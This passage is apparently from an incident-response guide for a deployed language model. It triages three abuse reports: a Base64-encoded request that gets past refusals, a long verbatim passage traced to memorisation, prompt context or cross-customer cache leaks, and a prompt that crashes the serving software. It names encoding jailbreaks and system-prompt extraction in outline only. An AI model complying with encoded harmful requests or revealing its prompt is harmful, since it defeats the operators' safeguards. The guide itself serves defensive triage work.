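For entry A, a reviewer decodes a copy of the prompt and finds a request for instructions that the model should refuse. The reviewer then checks whether the answer contains those instructions. Small models sometimes generate a false claim to have decoded Base64 and then answer a made-up question, in which case the attempt failed. If the answer contains the instructions and the log contains no tool calls or hidden text, this is a jailbreak, and no password change or server patch is needed. The team responsible for the model's safety can add the decoded request to the input filter's tests and to the refusal training, then check whether other encodings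 still work.

If the decoded text had asked for the system prompt, the owner would instead be the application's developer, who would compare the answer with the real prompt and replace any credentials that appeared in it.

Entry B is almost certainly a copy, because a match of 410 consecutive words is far too long to be accidental. To find its source, the reviewer searches everything the model received for the matching passage, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results. If the passage is there, the weights weren't the source, and the application's developer has to decide whether this user was entitled to see it.

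If the passage isn't there, the reviewer checks whether the handbook existed before the model's training cutoff and searches the training data for the passage. If there is a match, the model probably memorised it, and the reviewer sends the case to the team that manages the data. That team can immediately block the passage from answers, then remove it and any duplicates from the next model's training data, though the current model will still contain it.

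A more urgent possibility is that the text came from another customer's session. This may have happened if the handbook is newer than the training cutoff and the user's own session never contained it. Tests of vLLM and SGLang found failures to keep cached data separate, so the serving team should treat this as a possible breach and look for the same passage in other customers' recent requests.

Entry C goes to the serving team immediately because other users lost service. The team replays the short prompt on an isolated copy of the same software version. If the copy crashes, the team replaces the suspicious marker with ordinary words and tries again. If the crash doesn't recur, the marker is the likely cause, and the team can look for an existing advisory or report the fault to the software's developers. The fix is a patched version or a check that rejects the message before the faulty code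 runs.

If the short prompt causes no crash on its own, the team replays all 16 requests, half at a time. The team also uses the error log to judge how serious the case is. A failed list lookup in Python does nothing beyond the crash, but an access outside permitted memory could, so the team should keep that worker isolated until it has ruled out further harm.
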